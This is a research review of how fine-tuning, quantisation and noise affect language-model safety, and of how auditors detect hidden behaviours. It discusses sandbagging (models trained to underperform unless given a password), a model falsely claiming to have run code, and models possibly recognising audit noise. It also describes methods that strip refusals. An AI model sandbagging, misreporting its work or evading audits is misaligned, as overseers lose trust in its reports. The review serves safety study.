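Even a perfect sampler would draw from a distribution that the model was not trained to follow. The argument behind the bracket experiment depends on the assumption that ordinary training tends to find the solutions with the highest posterior probability. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem, and their retrained models add to that support.

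In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalise. Cullen and colleagues studied this in small networks that learn addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face. In their account, the generalising solution has the lower LLC and so the higher posterior probability, but the optimiser determines when the network reaches it. The posterior stays the same during training because the data do not change, yet the trained weights remain for a long time in a region of low posterior probability.

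In the two-weight model, more training never removes the mismatch between the local posterior and the spread of trained models. Gradient descent doesn't change w₁ − w₂, so trained models spread along the zero-loss line exactly as widely as their random starting weights did. The local posterior's standard deviation along that line is 1/√γ, which depends only on the γ the researcher chose.

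## How stable is alignment when a model is fine-tuned?

To find out how much the direction of fine-tuning matters, Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and subtracted the original weights from each. They stretched each difference to the length of a typical noise vector and tested the model at points along the resulting line,

θ(α) = θ₀ + α√d (θ₁ − θ₀)/‖θ₁ − θ₀‖,

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after fine-tuning and d is the number of weights. Setting α = 0.001 moves the weights as far as random noise of σ = 0.001 does, which for this model is about 87.

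When the weights were moved toward Alibaba's own long-context version of the model, which was trained on data similar to the original's, safety lasted about as long as it did under random noise. The basin was narrower and steeper in the direction produced by one pass of training on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with answers. The worst direction came from brief training on harmful requests. Safety collapsed rapidly along it, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

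Of the fine-tuning distances listed earlier for this model, the longest was in the harmless long-context direction (152) and the shortest was in the harmful direction (0.071). Alibaba may have kept safety examples in its long-context training, which would help explain the difference. However, at α = 0.001 the test point in the harmful direction is more than 1,200 times as far out as the training run went. The plot therefore shows the effect of moving far in that direction and doesn't measure how unsafe the fine-tuned model was.

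### What the new data contain

Peng and colleagues tested whether safe examples can keep a model in the basin. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Vicuna either on harmful examples alone or on the same examples mixed with an equal number of safe ones. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that the models no longer refused.

| Model | Original | Harmful data only | Harmful and safe data |
|---|---|---|---|
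| Llama-2 7B | 0.2 | 95.4 | 0.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.5 | 96.7 | 1.3 |

The mixed runs stayed safe even though they made twice as many passes through their data, so less training doesn't explain their safety. Peng and colleagues also plotted attack success on the plane through the weights of the original Llama-2 and its two fine-tuned versions. Training on harmful data alone moved the model out of the basin, while mixed training kept it inside.

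They conclude that safety survives as long as fine-tuning stays within the basin, which is true by definition because the basin is the region where the model refuses. The useful finding is that safe examples in the fine-tuning data can keep the weights there, probably because they reward refusals directly.

Peng and colleagues also argue that VISAGE, their score for safety under random noise, predicts how much harm fine-tuning will do. Llama-2 had a higher score than Vicuna and was slightly safer after the same harmful training. But the gap was at most four points on the full set of requests, and with only two models, a random score would rank them correctly half the time.

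Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety too. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Qi and colleagues, in which one pass through Alpaca raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* examines which harmless examples weaken safety. It uses Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with human-written answers, and ranks the examples by gradient size, meaning how strongly each would push the weights. Each fine-tuned model in the table was trained on 3,000 examples. Attack success is in percent.

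| Examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1 | 67.7 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4 | 48.9 | 15.1 |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7 | 52.8 | 9.8 |
| Middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8 | 59.3 | 4.9 |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification. A chat model tends to answer in paragraphs, so training it on a one-word answer produces a large gradient. The content of these examples is harmless, but the resulting weight updates also seem to undo some of the safety training.

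The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning lets a model drift back towards its pretrained behaviour. After training on examples with large gradients, Qwen's predictions were closer to the pretrained model's than after training on examples with mid-sized gradients (a divergence of 0.14 against 0.18), and further from the aligned model's (0.25 against 0.17). Large gradients also produce large steps, which could cause the damage by themselves, but the direction of the gradients probably matters too, because capping their size was not enough to prevent the damage.

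Comparing the directions directly gives modest support for this. In one weight matrix of Qwen's last layer, large-gradient examples pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than medium-gradient examples did, with a cosine of 0.119 against 0.104 on the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most. The middle layers showed no such difference.

### Is there a direction for safety?

If a few directions in weight space controlled safety, a developer could protect them during fine-tuning and let the weights change freely in other directions. An obvious candidate is the alignment direction, the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured, in relative units, how far three chat models could move along this direction, and along a direction produced by harmful fine-tuning, before they became unsafe.

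| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the resulting shape a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and thin in another. The shape is good evidence that tolerance varies greatly with direction. They go further, though, and treat movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as the main source of danger, because harmful updates are almost perpendicular to it (average cosine 0.0006).

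Only some perpendicular directions are dangerous, so being perpendicular can't be what makes an update harmful. In the same measurements, random directions had a cosine of 0.0085 with the alignment direction (an angle of 89.5 degrees), and Peng and colleagues found that random moves do little harm over a wide range.

This also affects how to read their defence, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

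L = L_task + λ‖Δ⊥‖²,

where Δ⊥ is the part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On four tasks with some harmful examples mixed in, the penalty cut Llama-2's average rate of unsafe answers from 35.5% to 6.9% and raised task performance from 63.1 to 65.6. Penalising the parallel part instead brought no improvement.

Yang and colleagues interpret this contrast as evidence for the narrow basin. But if the alignment direction is a single vector, more than 99.99% of the squared length of a typical update is perpendicular to it, so penalising the perpendicular part limits nearly all movement and penalising the parallel part limits almost none. Comparing the perpendicular penalty with a penalty on the total distance moved would show whether the alignment direction itself makes a difference.

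Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that no separate safety directions exist. In five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they split the change that alignment training made to each weight matrix into perpendicular directions, ranked by size. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful data and kept only the part of each update in the leading directions.

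Ponkshe and colleagues found that how much of an update survived depended on how many directions they kept, not on whether the update was useful or harmful. The leading directions influenced behaviour more than random ones, but they strengthened both mathematical skill and harmfulness. The researchers also trained on mathematics data containing some harmful examples and then removed the leading directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics.

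The results for the largest Qwen model tested are less clear-cut. The mixed training raised its mathematics score from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.30 to 1.96. Keeping only the part of the update in the leading quarter of alignment directions gave a mathematics score of 75% and a harmfulness of 1.56, while keeping a random quarter gave 75% and 1.40. The leading directions accounted for more of the harm at the same mathematics score. The difference is small but consistent with a partly separate safety direction.

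Ponkshe and colleagues also compared updates directly. For two updates, let Q₁ and Q₂ hold perpendicular unit vectors for the k₁ and k₂ leading directions of each. Their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set contains the other. If safety had its own directions, one would expect harmful fine-tuning and alignment training to overlap most, since they change safety in opposite ways. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was instead between useful and harmful fine-tuning.

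However, this measure can miss differences because it covers only the output side of each weight table. Suppose useful training adds the table abᵀ and harmful training adds acᵀ, where a, b and c are vectors and b is perpendicular to c. Both changes push the layer's output in the direction a, but the useful one responds to inputs like b and the harmful one to inputs like c. The two changes are perpendicular in weight space, yet their measured overlap is 1, and no filter on the output side can separate them. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping internal signals, so a filter on the input side might not do much better.

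The two sides of this dispute answer different questions. Chen and colleagues' harmful direction destroyed refusals but spared other skills, so directions that mainly damage safety do exist. Ponkshe and colleagues show that a developer can't find such directions just by looking at what alignment training changed, or subtract them cleanly from an update that mixes useful and harmful learning.

### Narrow training with broad effects

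Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave dangerous advice in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical or financial advice.

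Chen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They computed the direction in which fine-tuning on insecure code first moves the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with the direction for secure code. General knowledge was equally robust in both directions, but the safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction. However, their safety test measured whether the model refuses harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that their own misaligned models changed little on a similar test, and concluded that emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless questions. The narrow basin may therefore reflect a related loss of refusals rather than emergent misalignment itself.

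A variant of the two-weight model shows why narrow data might have broad effects. Let a weight g affect all answers and a weight n affect only financial ones. Suppose the harmfulness of an answer is 3g on ordinary questions and 3g + n on financial questions, so the shared weight has a stronger effect. Training on bad financial advice pushes 3g + n towards 1. The narrow solution (g, n) = (0, 1) fits the training data perfectly and leaves ordinary answers harmless.

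Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.3, 0.1) rather than at the narrow solution, because the loss is three times as steep in g as in n. Ordinary answers then have a harmfulness of 0.9. This solution is 0.32 from the start, while the narrow one is 1 away. Both lie on a flat line of zero loss, so a model that is harmful only on finance has the same training loss as one that is harmful in general. Training on harmless answers to ordinary questions as well would make the losses differ, because those answers push g back to zero.

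Experiments on real models suggest the same thing. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the efficiency and stability of general and narrow solutions and found the general one much easier to reach. If the general solution is also more stable, training should be more likely to stay there once it arrives. The size of the region would then be a disadvantage for the developer.

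In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for solutions that fit the narrow data without damaging the model's general behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, which might move the weights from one minimum to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better general behaviour.

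The largest such difference was small, and it shrank steadily as the number of tested answers grew, as a chance difference would. How well a model had learned the bad data predicted misalignment. All the runs may have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima with the same problem. The search varied only the schedule, on one model and one dataset, so it doesn't rule out a narrow solution that other methods could reach.

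Domingues and colleagues add that "misaligned" may not describe a single region either. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, and compared most of the models with controls trained on good answers to the same prompts. Models with nearly equal overall rates of misalignment could have very different rates of the individual behaviours. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

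### Realignment and the length of answers

If misalignment is easy to cause, it may also be easy to reverse. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Throughout, they tested the model on eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each. At first, the model seemed to have reached a very stable aligned region, because forty safe examples were enough to greatly reduce misaligned answers and the second round of risky advice had little effect.

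However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent realignment may therefore have been partly a switch to a different style of answer. The experiment used one base model, but it gives reason for caution about any study that infers a stable region from how quickly a model recovers.

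Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sharp turn in the path of the weights during training. Rao and colleagues also looked for such a turn. They saw one in the first round of risky advice but not in the later rounds, so behaviour can evidently change without one.

### Training with noise

Developers might also make good behaviour more durable before anyone fine-tunes the model. Chen and colleagues tried this with a noise-augmented optimiser. At each step it adds fresh noise to the weights, calculates the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses that gradient to update the original ones. This minimises the average loss over a cloud of nearby weights, which for small noise is approximately

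L(θ) + ½σ²(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d),

where h₁ to h_d are the curvatures of the loss in d perpendicular directions. Training therefore favours solutions with a low total curvature.

Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights in this way, using σ = 0.01, and compared it with one trained with the standard AdamW optimiser. They then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca with ordinary training and measured how well each still predicted the kind of text it was pretrained on.

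| | AdamW | Noise-augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the original web text | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test | 38.3 | 40.8 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 94.1 | 80.1 |

The noise-trained model started slightly worse but ended better. Its loss rose by 0.40 instead of 0.55, so the method prevented about a quarter of the forgetting. Despite its wider basin, it learned the Alpaca data at nearly the same rate as the other model.

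Chen and colleagues' own measurements don't support their conjecture, mentioned earlier, that well-meant fine-tuning does less damage than random noise of the same length. Random noise of length 113 raised the AdamW model's loss from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, raised it to 4.90 after the weights had moved only 1.1. (So much damage from web text suggests that the training was unusually aggressive.)

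They also describe a strict correspondence between tolerance of noise and resistance to forgetting, but one of their comparison models doesn't fit. A model trained with continuous dropout, another way of adding noise, tolerated random noise better than the AdamW model but forgot more when fine-tuned on C4. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst nearby weights instead of average ones, did slightly better than the noise-augmented method for C4 fine-tuning up to a distance of about 2.3, and worse beyond that.

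The experiment measured forgetting of ordinary text in a very small model, so its relevance to the safety of large models is uncertain. The formula also gives reason for doubt, because training puts little pressure on a single fragile direction. With σ = 0.01, a direction with a curvature of 100 adds only 0.005 to the average loss, but moving the weights by 1 along it would raise the loss by 50 if the loss stays quadratic.

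### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Another approach is to repair the model after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, believe this is possible because fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of weight space without erasing it. They compared the losses of six models on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlations between the two sets of losses were 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful content, but only 0.01 to 0.55 on data from the new task.

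These correlations are weak evidence that safety survived. A correlation doesn't change if every loss falls by the same amount, and Llama-3 8B's average loss on harmful content fell from 8.54 to 8.09. That drop makes each token about 57% more likely on average, and a ten-token sequence about 90 times as likely. In Bach and colleagues' main experiments, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 24.7%, even though the correlation for that model was 0.994.

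The repair method may work whether or not this explanation is right. It looks for a weight change that makes harmful text less likely while limiting the damage to the new task. The change is

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm,

where ∇L_harm is the direction that raises the loss on harmful text fastest and H is the table of curvatures of the task loss. Multiplying by the inverse of H produces large moves where the task loss is flat and small ones where it is steep.

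For example, take two directions in which the loss on harmful text has a slope of 1, while the task loss has curvatures of 1 and 100. The formula moves the weights by 1 and 0.01. This raises the loss on harmful text by 1.01 and the task loss by 0.505. Moving equally far in both directions, with the same increase in task loss, would raise the loss on harmful text by only 0.2.

Calculating H for billions of weights is impractical. Bach and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and approximated the inverse of H for the added weights only. They fine-tuned three models on Dolly and then applied the repair. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

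| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 |

The repair also made safety more robust to noise. It raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's VISAGE score from 21.1 to 56.1, while the best rival method reached 32.1. These scores don't seem comparable with those in the gradient-selection study, where ordinary fine-tuning on randomly chosen Dolly examples gave a score of 57.0. The original Qwen model's score of 78.5 in that study therefore may not mean that the repair recovered only part of the basin.

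The repair only partly worked against harder attacks, which write the start of the model's answer so that it is already past the point where it would normally refuse. These attacks succeeded on 47.4% of requests for the original Llama-3.1, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after repair. Bach and colleagues tested models of 7 and 8 billion weights and changed only the LoRA weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger models or after full fine-tuning.

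### Stable misbehaviour

A wide basin preserves whatever behaviour it contains, good or bad. The smoothing bound described earlier applies to any score between 0 and 1, including the rate of dangerous advice. With noise of σ = 0.003, if 90% of a model's noisy copies gave such advice, most would still do so after any weight change shorter than 0.0038. A developer who wants good behaviour to survive fine-tuning therefore needs to consider when in training to widen the basin. The noise-augmented optimiser made GPT-2's pretrained behaviour harder to displace, and a large language model's pretrained behaviour includes much that safety training is meant to remove.

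There is some evidence that unwanted pretrained behaviour persists. The drift back towards pretrained predictions after harmless fine-tuning suggests that alignment training suppresses some pretrained behaviour without removing it. Zhang and colleagues looked for traces of pretraining in their misaligned models by comparing harmlessness scores on each question. The scores of the pretrained and misaligned models had an average correlation of about 0.3 on the two larger question sets. This correlation is modest, and some questions may draw worse answers from any model.

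The evidence on removing emergent misalignment is mixed. Rao and colleagues' corrected experiment suggests that a few safe examples are not the quick cure they first seemed to be. Domingues and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that existing treatments reduce emergent misalignment but do not eliminate it. They cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which models given some of these treatments passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues.

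## What does an audit of one checkpoint say about its neighbours?

An audit is a systematic search for unwanted behaviour in a model, usually before its release. Auditors send the model thousands of prompts, inspect its internal signals and sometimes train it a little. The results apply to a single file on the point view and to a set of models on the region view. An auditor who takes the region view has to specify the set, for example as every model that a named program can produce by rounding the file to 8 bits, along with which behaviour should stay the same and how much change is acceptable.

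Four kinds of change are common. They differ in what determines the new weights, and so in how much an auditor can test in advance.

| Change | What determines the new weights | What an auditor can test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to fewer bits | The file, the rounding method and sometimes some sample text | Every format on a list |
| Small update by the developer | The developer's new training data | The updated file, once it exists |
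| Fine-tuning by a customer | The customer's data and settings | A sample of likely cases |
| Merging | The other models and the mixing proportions | A few chosen partners |

### Rounding to fewer bits

Rounding a model with 7.6 billion weights to 16 bits moves it a distance of about 3, as estimated earlier, which is far less than the noise it can absorb. But people who run models on their own computers often use about 4 bits per weight, which leaves 16 possible values within each small group of weights. If typical weights are near 0.02 and each group has 128 of them, neighbouring values are about 0.007 apart. The typical error is then 0.002, and the model moves a distance of about 170. In Chen and colleagues' test, random noise of that size lowered Qwen2.5-7B's coding score by two points, and its safety score stayed constant only up to half that size. Rounding to 8 bits moves the model about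 10, so it should be harmless, and 4-bit rounding should be borderline.

Measurements roughly agree, but the rounding method matters at least as much as the number of bits. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format from six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The formats included GGUF, a family popular on personal computers, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. In nine combinations, a standard text-quality score held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by more than ten percentage points. The table lists six of them, with changes in percentage points.

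| Model | Format | Text quality | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4 bits | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4 bits | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models had this problem, but GGUF formats with 4 or more bits never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, as judged by a language model. One of the six 4-bit GGUF models still failed the study's wider safety checks. The difference may arise because AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide which rounding errors matter most, which GGUF does not require. If the sample contains no harmful requests, the errors that affect refusals may not be treated as important. Kadadekar did not test this explanation.

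Inspecting the models' internal signals would not have caught the problem. In every rounded model that Kadadekar checked, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests inside the network barely moved (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.97). The opening words of refusals did change, becoming more varied in the models that lost the most refusals. This fits the earlier observation that a stock opening often determines whether the model refuses.

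Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared four rounding methods on two somewhat larger models, using 1,067 difficult prompts (*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, 2025). The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
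| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so an auditor who approves a rounding method on one model can't assume it is safe for another. When human experts rated the 2-bit QUIP# version of Llama, about half of the drop in safe answers came from gibberish and repetition rather than harmful answers. Rounding can also make a model refuse more often, according to earlier work that *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews.

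The largest losses were in models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and neither study tested a model with more than 8 billion. Larger models tolerate noise better, so they may lose less. However, this reasoning doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that rounding can activate harmful behaviour that the full-precision model suppresses. An audit of the full-precision file could miss such behaviour.

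### What 44 passes establish

When there are too many possible neighbours to test, an auditor can test a random sample. Suppose a share q of all random perturbations of a given size would pass some test. The chance that n independent perturbations all pass is qⁿ. If q is 0.9, the chance that 44 of them all pass is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%, and it is lower still for any smaller q. So if 44 out of 44 pass, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that at least

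0.01^(1/44) ≈ 0.90

of such perturbations pass. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so 44 draws are enough for a model of any size. Stronger claims are more expensive. Showing that 99% pass takes 459 draws without a failure, and showing that 99.9% pass takes 4,603. If one draw fails, even the 90% claim needs 64 draws instead of 44.

The claim that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged comes from a slightly stricter version of this calculation. Chen and colleagues report a sample size of 100,000. With that many draws, the claim would be true even if 9,700 had failed, so it is compatible with many bad directions.

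Each pass is also uncertain because the test has a limited number of prompts. A noisy copy that refuses all 520 AdvBench requests might still comply with up to 0.9% of similar requests, at the same confidence level.

More importantly, the 90% refers only to the kind of noise the auditor used. As discussed earlier, random noise says little about directions that training would choose, and 44 draws barely help: in a space of 7.6 billion dimensions, they capture on average only about six billionths of the squared length of any direction fixed in advance. (The smoothing bound does cover every direction, but only for moves much shorter than ordinary fine-tuning.)

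The formula does work for fine-tuning if the auditor samples fine-tuning runs instead of noise. For example, a company could choose 44 customers at random, train a copy of the model on each customer's data and test the copies. If all 44 pass, the company can be 99% confident that at least 90% of its customers' models would pass, as long as future customers resemble current ones. With 10,000 customers, that bound still allows up to 1,000 unsafe models. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who would choose training data that removes the safety behaviour.

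### Using neighbours to find hidden behaviour

Auditors can also move a model's weights to learn about the original file. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed a way to distinguish two models that give the same answers in every test although one of them misbehaves in some situation the auditor hasn't thought of. The auditor writes blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, updating only a random share p of the trainable weights. The measure of interest is

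R = (behaviour score after training a share p) / (behaviour score after training all the weights).

A model that already has the behaviour should reach a high R with a smaller share of the weights.

Simple arithmetic suggests why training a middling share of the weights works best. In plain gradient descent, training a random 5% of the weights gives roughly 5% of the progress per step. Suppose a model with the hidden behaviour needs 5 steps to show it when all the weights are trained, and a clean model needs 50. If the auditor allows 100 steps, both models show the behaviour. With 5% of the weights, they need 100 and 1,000 steps, so only the first model shows it. With 0.1%, they need 5,000 and 50,000 steps, so neither does.

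Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a bad habit such as endorsing faulty reasoning or leaving out safety warnings. The habit appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten common auditing attacks produced these habits no more often in the five models than in clean control models. After further training limited to 5% of the weights, all five models showed their habit more strongly than the controls did.

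The team then dropped the controls and trained each model on all five habits. Under the restriction, four of the five models learned their own habit almost as fully as with unrestricted training, but not the other four habits. The fifth model's own habit was leaving tasks unfinished, which none of the five learned well.

The method also separated seven models with hidden behaviours, built by other researchers, from the original Qwen3-14B. The training examples in this test were only related to the hidden behaviour, which is closer to a real audit. But the team had chosen these seven models partly because they showed their behaviour clearly before any further training.

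The most interesting test involved a flaw nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. The team's own prompts didn't reveal this, although a large automated search by other researchers had. With 5% of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for fabricated code runs and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The gap is large, but safety training probably makes the last two behaviours harder to teach to any model. A similar model that doesn't fabricate code runs would have been a better control.

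One such comparison involved Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations. Gemma needed a smaller share of the weights than Qwen and OLMo models did to learn to express distress openly. But different model families may simply learn at different rates, and Gemma's share was 15% to 25% in one experiment and 5% in another.

Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. An auditor also has to guess the behaviour to write examples of it, and a positive result doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour.

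*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that needs no such guess and leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged. The method trains a second, presumably clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations (its internal signals) on ordinary prompts, then searches for prompts on which the two models still differ. One suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On those prompts the mismatch was 204 standard deviations above its ordinary level, compared with 3.7 for prompts that almost fitted the trigger. For a model whose trigger combined two conditions, the figures were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7. These results suggest that auditors can learn a good deal about hidden behaviour from the exact stored weights without sampling their neighbours.

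### Does noise expose hidden abilities?

Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. A model that sandbags on a test of hacking skill, for example, might look safe to release when it isn't. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed detecting sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. They reasoned that noise should not improve a model that is already performing as well as it can, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform.

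Gan and Isola's work on neural thickets seems to weaken the first part of that reasoning. They found many noisy copies that scored at least as well as the original, in models that nobody had trained to sandbag. An auditor who tries several noise levels and keeps the best score will often see an improvement by chance.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the idea on two Llama models with 70 billion weights. Their team, led by the UK AI Security Institute, had trained both models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. For each task, they divided the best accuracy under noise by the accuracy without it. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed normally, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If these spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normally distributed,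 a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 40% of the sandbagged tasks and 36% of the normal ones. Noise worked much better on models that had only been told to underperform, where it typically doubled the score.

Smaller replications also had mixed results. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B for only some random seeds, again using a prompt that told the model to underperform. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* calls noise "surprisingly ineffective" in one of its tests.

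Another worry is that a model might notice the noise and change its behaviour. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added noise to eight models' activations for one of two sentences and asked each model which one. At suitable noise levels, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. In a second test with only one sentence, most models reported strong noise at least 95.9% of the time, and no model reported noise more than 12.6% of the time when none had been added.

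If a sandbagging model could recognise an audit this way, it might keep underperforming, and a negative result would be weaker evidence against sandbagging. But the experiment differed from such an audit in two ways. The noise affected the activations for only one sentence, so the models could compare that sentence with the rest of the prompt, whereas noise in the weights affects every token, including the question. The researchers also asked the models about the noise directly, and did not test whether models act on it without being asked. Fornasiere and colleagues are more concerned that models could recognise training, since some developers use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, only during training.

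### One demonstration

Brief fine-tuning was much better than noise at recovering hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which a red team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and a blue team had to find the two. The blue team first used prompts and internal signals, and classified only one model correctly. It was then allowed to train the models, and fine-tuned each on a single correct solution to a test problem. This restored the full ability of Cedar, one of the sandbagging models. It would also have exposed the other, Oak, by raising its score about 35 points on the one hacking test where it underperformed, but the team ran out of time to try this.

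However, the training also helped honest models. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team wrongly continued to suspect it. Part of that gain may have been luck, because the team kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score. In the end, the team made only two correct classifications out of five.

The choice of training task also mattered. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on one usually restored its ability on others. Oak underperformed on one test, and training it on the others did not reveal this. An auditor who trains a checkpoint on the wrong tasks, and so examines the wrong neighbours, could therefore miss a hidden ability that training on a single relevant example would recover.

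For dangerous abilities, such false alarms are less of a problem than they seem, because if one example is enough to make a model a capable hacker, a customer with access to fine-tuning could do the same, whether or not the original model was hiding the ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. They caution that models trained to perform well only when given a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to.

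### Auditing the file or the region

The best argument for auditing the exact deployed file is that doing so requires no assumption about its neighbours. The rounding results show that such assumptions can fail badly. A developer who audits a 16-bit model and then serves a 4-bit version has not tested the model its users receive. Kadadekar concludes that stable quality scores never justify skipping direct safety tests of a rounded model, and treats even the 5-bit GGUF format, which changed refusals very little, as still needing review.

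Repeating the audit for each rounded model takes effort, so Kadadekar suggests a shortcut, a score based on how much the wording of refusals has changed. The score flagged all nine problem cases and one near miss, and marked 23 of the 45 rounded models as low risk. But its settings came from the same 45 models, and it needs a sample of each model's refusals, so a developer would still have to run many of the harmful prompts.

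Auditing a region makes more sense when the developer can't see the final file. Anyone can round, fine-tune or merge a model with downloadable weights, and those users would learn little about the result from an audit of the original. But testing a region by hand takes a lot of labour. The blue team in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model, and still got most of them wrong. Repeating that effort on 44 neighbours would take more than 2,000 person-hours. Automated tests are much faster. Kane and colleagues' limited training runs on 8-billion-weight models took about 18 minutes each on one high-end chip.

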